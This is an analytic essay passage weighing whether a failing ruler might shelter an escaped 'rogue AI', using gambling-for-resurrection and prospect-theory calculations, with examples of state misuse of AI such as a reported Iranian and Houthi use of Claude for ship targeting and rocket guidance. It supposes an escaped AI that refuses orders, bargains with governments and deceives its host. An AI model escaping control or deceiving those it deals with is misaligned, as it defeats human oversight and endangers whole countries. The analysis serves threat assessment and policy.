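The idea of gambling for resurrection comes from banking. If a bank is about to fail, its managers may make very risky loans. The bank survives if the loans pay off, and if they go bad, the depositors or the government lose even more, while the managers lose only jobs they were about to lose anyway. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied this reasoning to war. A leader who expects to lose office over a failing war may continue or escalate it, because a lucky victory would keep him in office and further losses would fall mainly on his country.

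Suppose that staying in power is worth 40 to a ruler and losing it leaves him with 0. Hosting a rogue AI will provoke a response that topples him unless the AI can defeat it, which it has a 25 percent chance of doing. Hosting is therefore worth 10 to him. The country gains 20 if the AI succeeds and loses 60 if it fails, so on average it loses 40. Whether the ruler hosts the AI depends on how likely he is to keep power if he refuses.

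| The ruler's situation | Value of refusing | Value of hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent chance of staying in power | 38 | 10 |
| 10 percent chance of staying in power | 4 | 10 |
| 10 percent chance, with safe exile only if he refuses | 13 | −5 |

A secure ruler refuses the AI's offer and one who expects to fall accepts it, even though the offer is the same and would be terrible for the country. The last row assumes that exile is worth 10 and that a ruler who falls after hosting the AI faces prison or death, worth −20. Under those assumptions, he refuses even though he will probably lose power. Other governments could therefore discourage a desperate ruler by offering him safe exile, as Russia did for Assad, on condition that he not host the AI.

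Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 shows how hard it is to identify such a gamble. The navy expected to force Britain to make peace within months, at the risk of bringing in the United States. The United States joined the war in April, and Germany lost it the next year. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans explained the decision as a gamble by leaders who feared that even a moderate defeat would bring revolution. Cebul and his co-authors cite Scott Wolford's different account, in which German leaders had concluded that the United States would join the war whatever they did. A believable American promise to stay out might have restrained them if Wolford is right, but it might have failed if Goemans is right, because their main fear was revolution at home.

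None of the three rulers clearly expects to fall. A European official quoted by Khaleej Times thought the war had strengthened Iran's government and consolidated power around its most hardline figures. That may overstate the strength of a government that has run short of money, but Iran's leaders act as if they can outlast Trump. Putin has no obvious rival. Kim has growing trade with China, a Russian alliance and nuclear weapons, so he has little reason to risk everything by hosting a rogue AI. North Korea is also the most isolated of the three countries, which suggests that heavy sanctions are a poor way to identify a desperate ruler.

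### How people choose when facing losses

A ruler might also take a bad risk for psychological reasons, even with no prospect of passing the losses on to others. *Prospect Theory*, a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, reported how people chose between imaginary bets. Offered a certain gain of 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000, 80 percent of participants took the certain gain. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent took the gamble. Its average loss was higher, at 3,200, but it gave them a chance of losing nothing.

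Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have or think they ought to have. Each extra unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot may risk losing more for a chance to win everything back.

In the earlier example, the regime's position was worth 100 before sanctions and is worth 40 now. Suppose an AI offers it a 25 percent chance of getting back to 100 and a 75 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The gamble is worth only 25 on average. But a ruler who still compares outcomes with 100 sees a certain loss of 60 if he refuses and a 75 percent chance of losing 100 if he accepts. By the two psychologists' 1992 estimates, a loss of x hurts in proportion to x^0.88, and people treat a 75 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 63 percent.

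Refuse: 60^0.88 = 36.7

Host: 0.63 × 100^0.88 = 36.0

The gamble hurts slightly less, so he takes it. If he has instead got used to 40 and measures from there, he sees a large chance of losing what he has, and on the same estimates he refuses by a wide margin.

Under prospect theory, a ruler is more likely to gamble if he has not accepted his losses, and whether he has may depend on how recent they are. North Korea has lived under heavy sanctions for so long that Kim has probably never thought of normal trade with the West as his. Iran was selling oil worth perhaps $40 billion a year until 2026, and its rulers surely want that income back. Iran would therefore be more likely than North Korea to take the risk today. The four-premise argument would not account for this difference, because it covers only how little a state has left to lose.

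The laboratory finding that people take more risks when facing losses is solid. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 experiments with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same general pattern, though often a weaker one. Whether it applies to governments is much less certain. The participants knew the odds, whereas nobody could tell a ruler the probability that a rogue AI would keep its word. Governments also deliberate in groups, over days or months. Cebul and colleagues cite research in which experienced decision-makers took fewer risks than the public when facing losses, though those decision-makers may not resemble the commanders around Khamenei.

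Analysts may also choose the reference point afterwards to fit whatever a leader did. The political scientist Rose McDermott used prospect theory to explain why Jimmy Carter approved a risky attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in April 1980. He had lost the hostages and much of his popularity, and wanted both back. But if he had refused, an analyst could have said that he had adjusted to the losses and was protecting what remained. Unless rulers reveal what they regard as normal, analysts can use the theory to suggest who might gamble, but not to predict reliably who will.

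### What these states already get from AI and hacking

A ruler also has to ask what a rogue AI would give him that he cannot get more safely. North Korea already profits from theft. It has used cryptocurrency since about 2016, and its hackers have since stolen billions of dollars' worth, mostly from exchanges and similar companies. In early 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single theft. That is more than three times the country's recorded exports for that year, although thieves lose part of such a haul when they convert it into usable money.

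North Korea also earns money from programmers who work remotely for foreign companies under false names. Each can bring in up to $300,000 a year, according to American guidance that Arnold cites. One American helped such workers get jobs at 309 companies. The workers now use AI to write their applications and disguise their faces on video. They also use language models to answer questions in technical interviews, according to a report by the security company TrendAI (LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*). They have increasingly applied to AI companies, so North Korea might eventually steal a powerful model and control it instead of sheltering a rogue one.

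The autonomous agents that Arnold expects could remove a weakness in today's sanctions-evasion networks. People still manage these networks, and investigators uncover them through paperwork errors or by arresting someone important. Software agents could make fewer errors and instantly replace a lost member of the network. That would be valuable to Iran and North Korea, but they could use obedient agents for it and would not need a system that refuses orders.

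Iran's security services and the Houthis have gone further with ordinary commercial accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships* (2026) summarises a September threat report by the AI company Anthropic. A user linked to Iran combined satellite images, ship transponder codes and news of naval movements to recommend American ships as targets. An Iranian security unit analysed 155,216 tweets to profile 6,388 opponents of the government. A Houthi group in Yemen used several copies of Claude to write and check guidance software for rockets and a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres.

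Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which show what these users attempted but not whether their missiles work or whether anyone fired at the ships. The company banned 16 accounts linked to Iranian paramilitary and security agencies and shared its findings on the naval targeting with government authorities. A rogue AI would have no supplier to ban its users or report them. But losing an account is only a partial setback. TrendAI described a hacker who switched to a Chinese service when an American one became unreliable. States can also download open-weight models, whose weights are public, and run them where no company can watch.

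Commercial services have another advantage over hosting. When an Iranian officer uses an American model, the company supplies the chips and electricity. A host would have to find, power and defend its own chips, and would probably have to give the AI some of the computing power for its own purposes. A few hundred smuggled chips might be less useful to the regime than accounts under false names.

Only what a rogue AI offers beyond these alternatives should count as a gain from hosting. If ordinary AI and hacking could provide 6 of the 8 that the invented regime hoped to gain, hosting would add only 2. That is less than the expected loss of 3 from further sanctions alone, so the regime should refuse even if it faced no risk of being bombed. These figures may be roughly right for a government that mainly wants forged documents, stolen money or help with rocket software.

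The argument for hosting becomes stronger again if the escaped system is far more capable than anything else available. An AI that could expose every foreign spy in Iran, or find a way past the American blockade, might be worth 20 to the regime, more than the expected loss of 9.9 in the earlier example, which included a risk of losing power. The lead might last only until other developers caught up, but a ruler who feared losing power within months would not mind. No AI is publicly known to have done either.

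A more capable AI would also be more dangerous to its host and more frightening to other governments. If it could outwit American and Israeli intelligence, the Revolutionary Guards would have little chance of noticing when it deceived them. The ruler would therefore have more to lose as well as more to gain, and he would have to rely partly on the AI's own advice about whether hosting it was still worth the risk.
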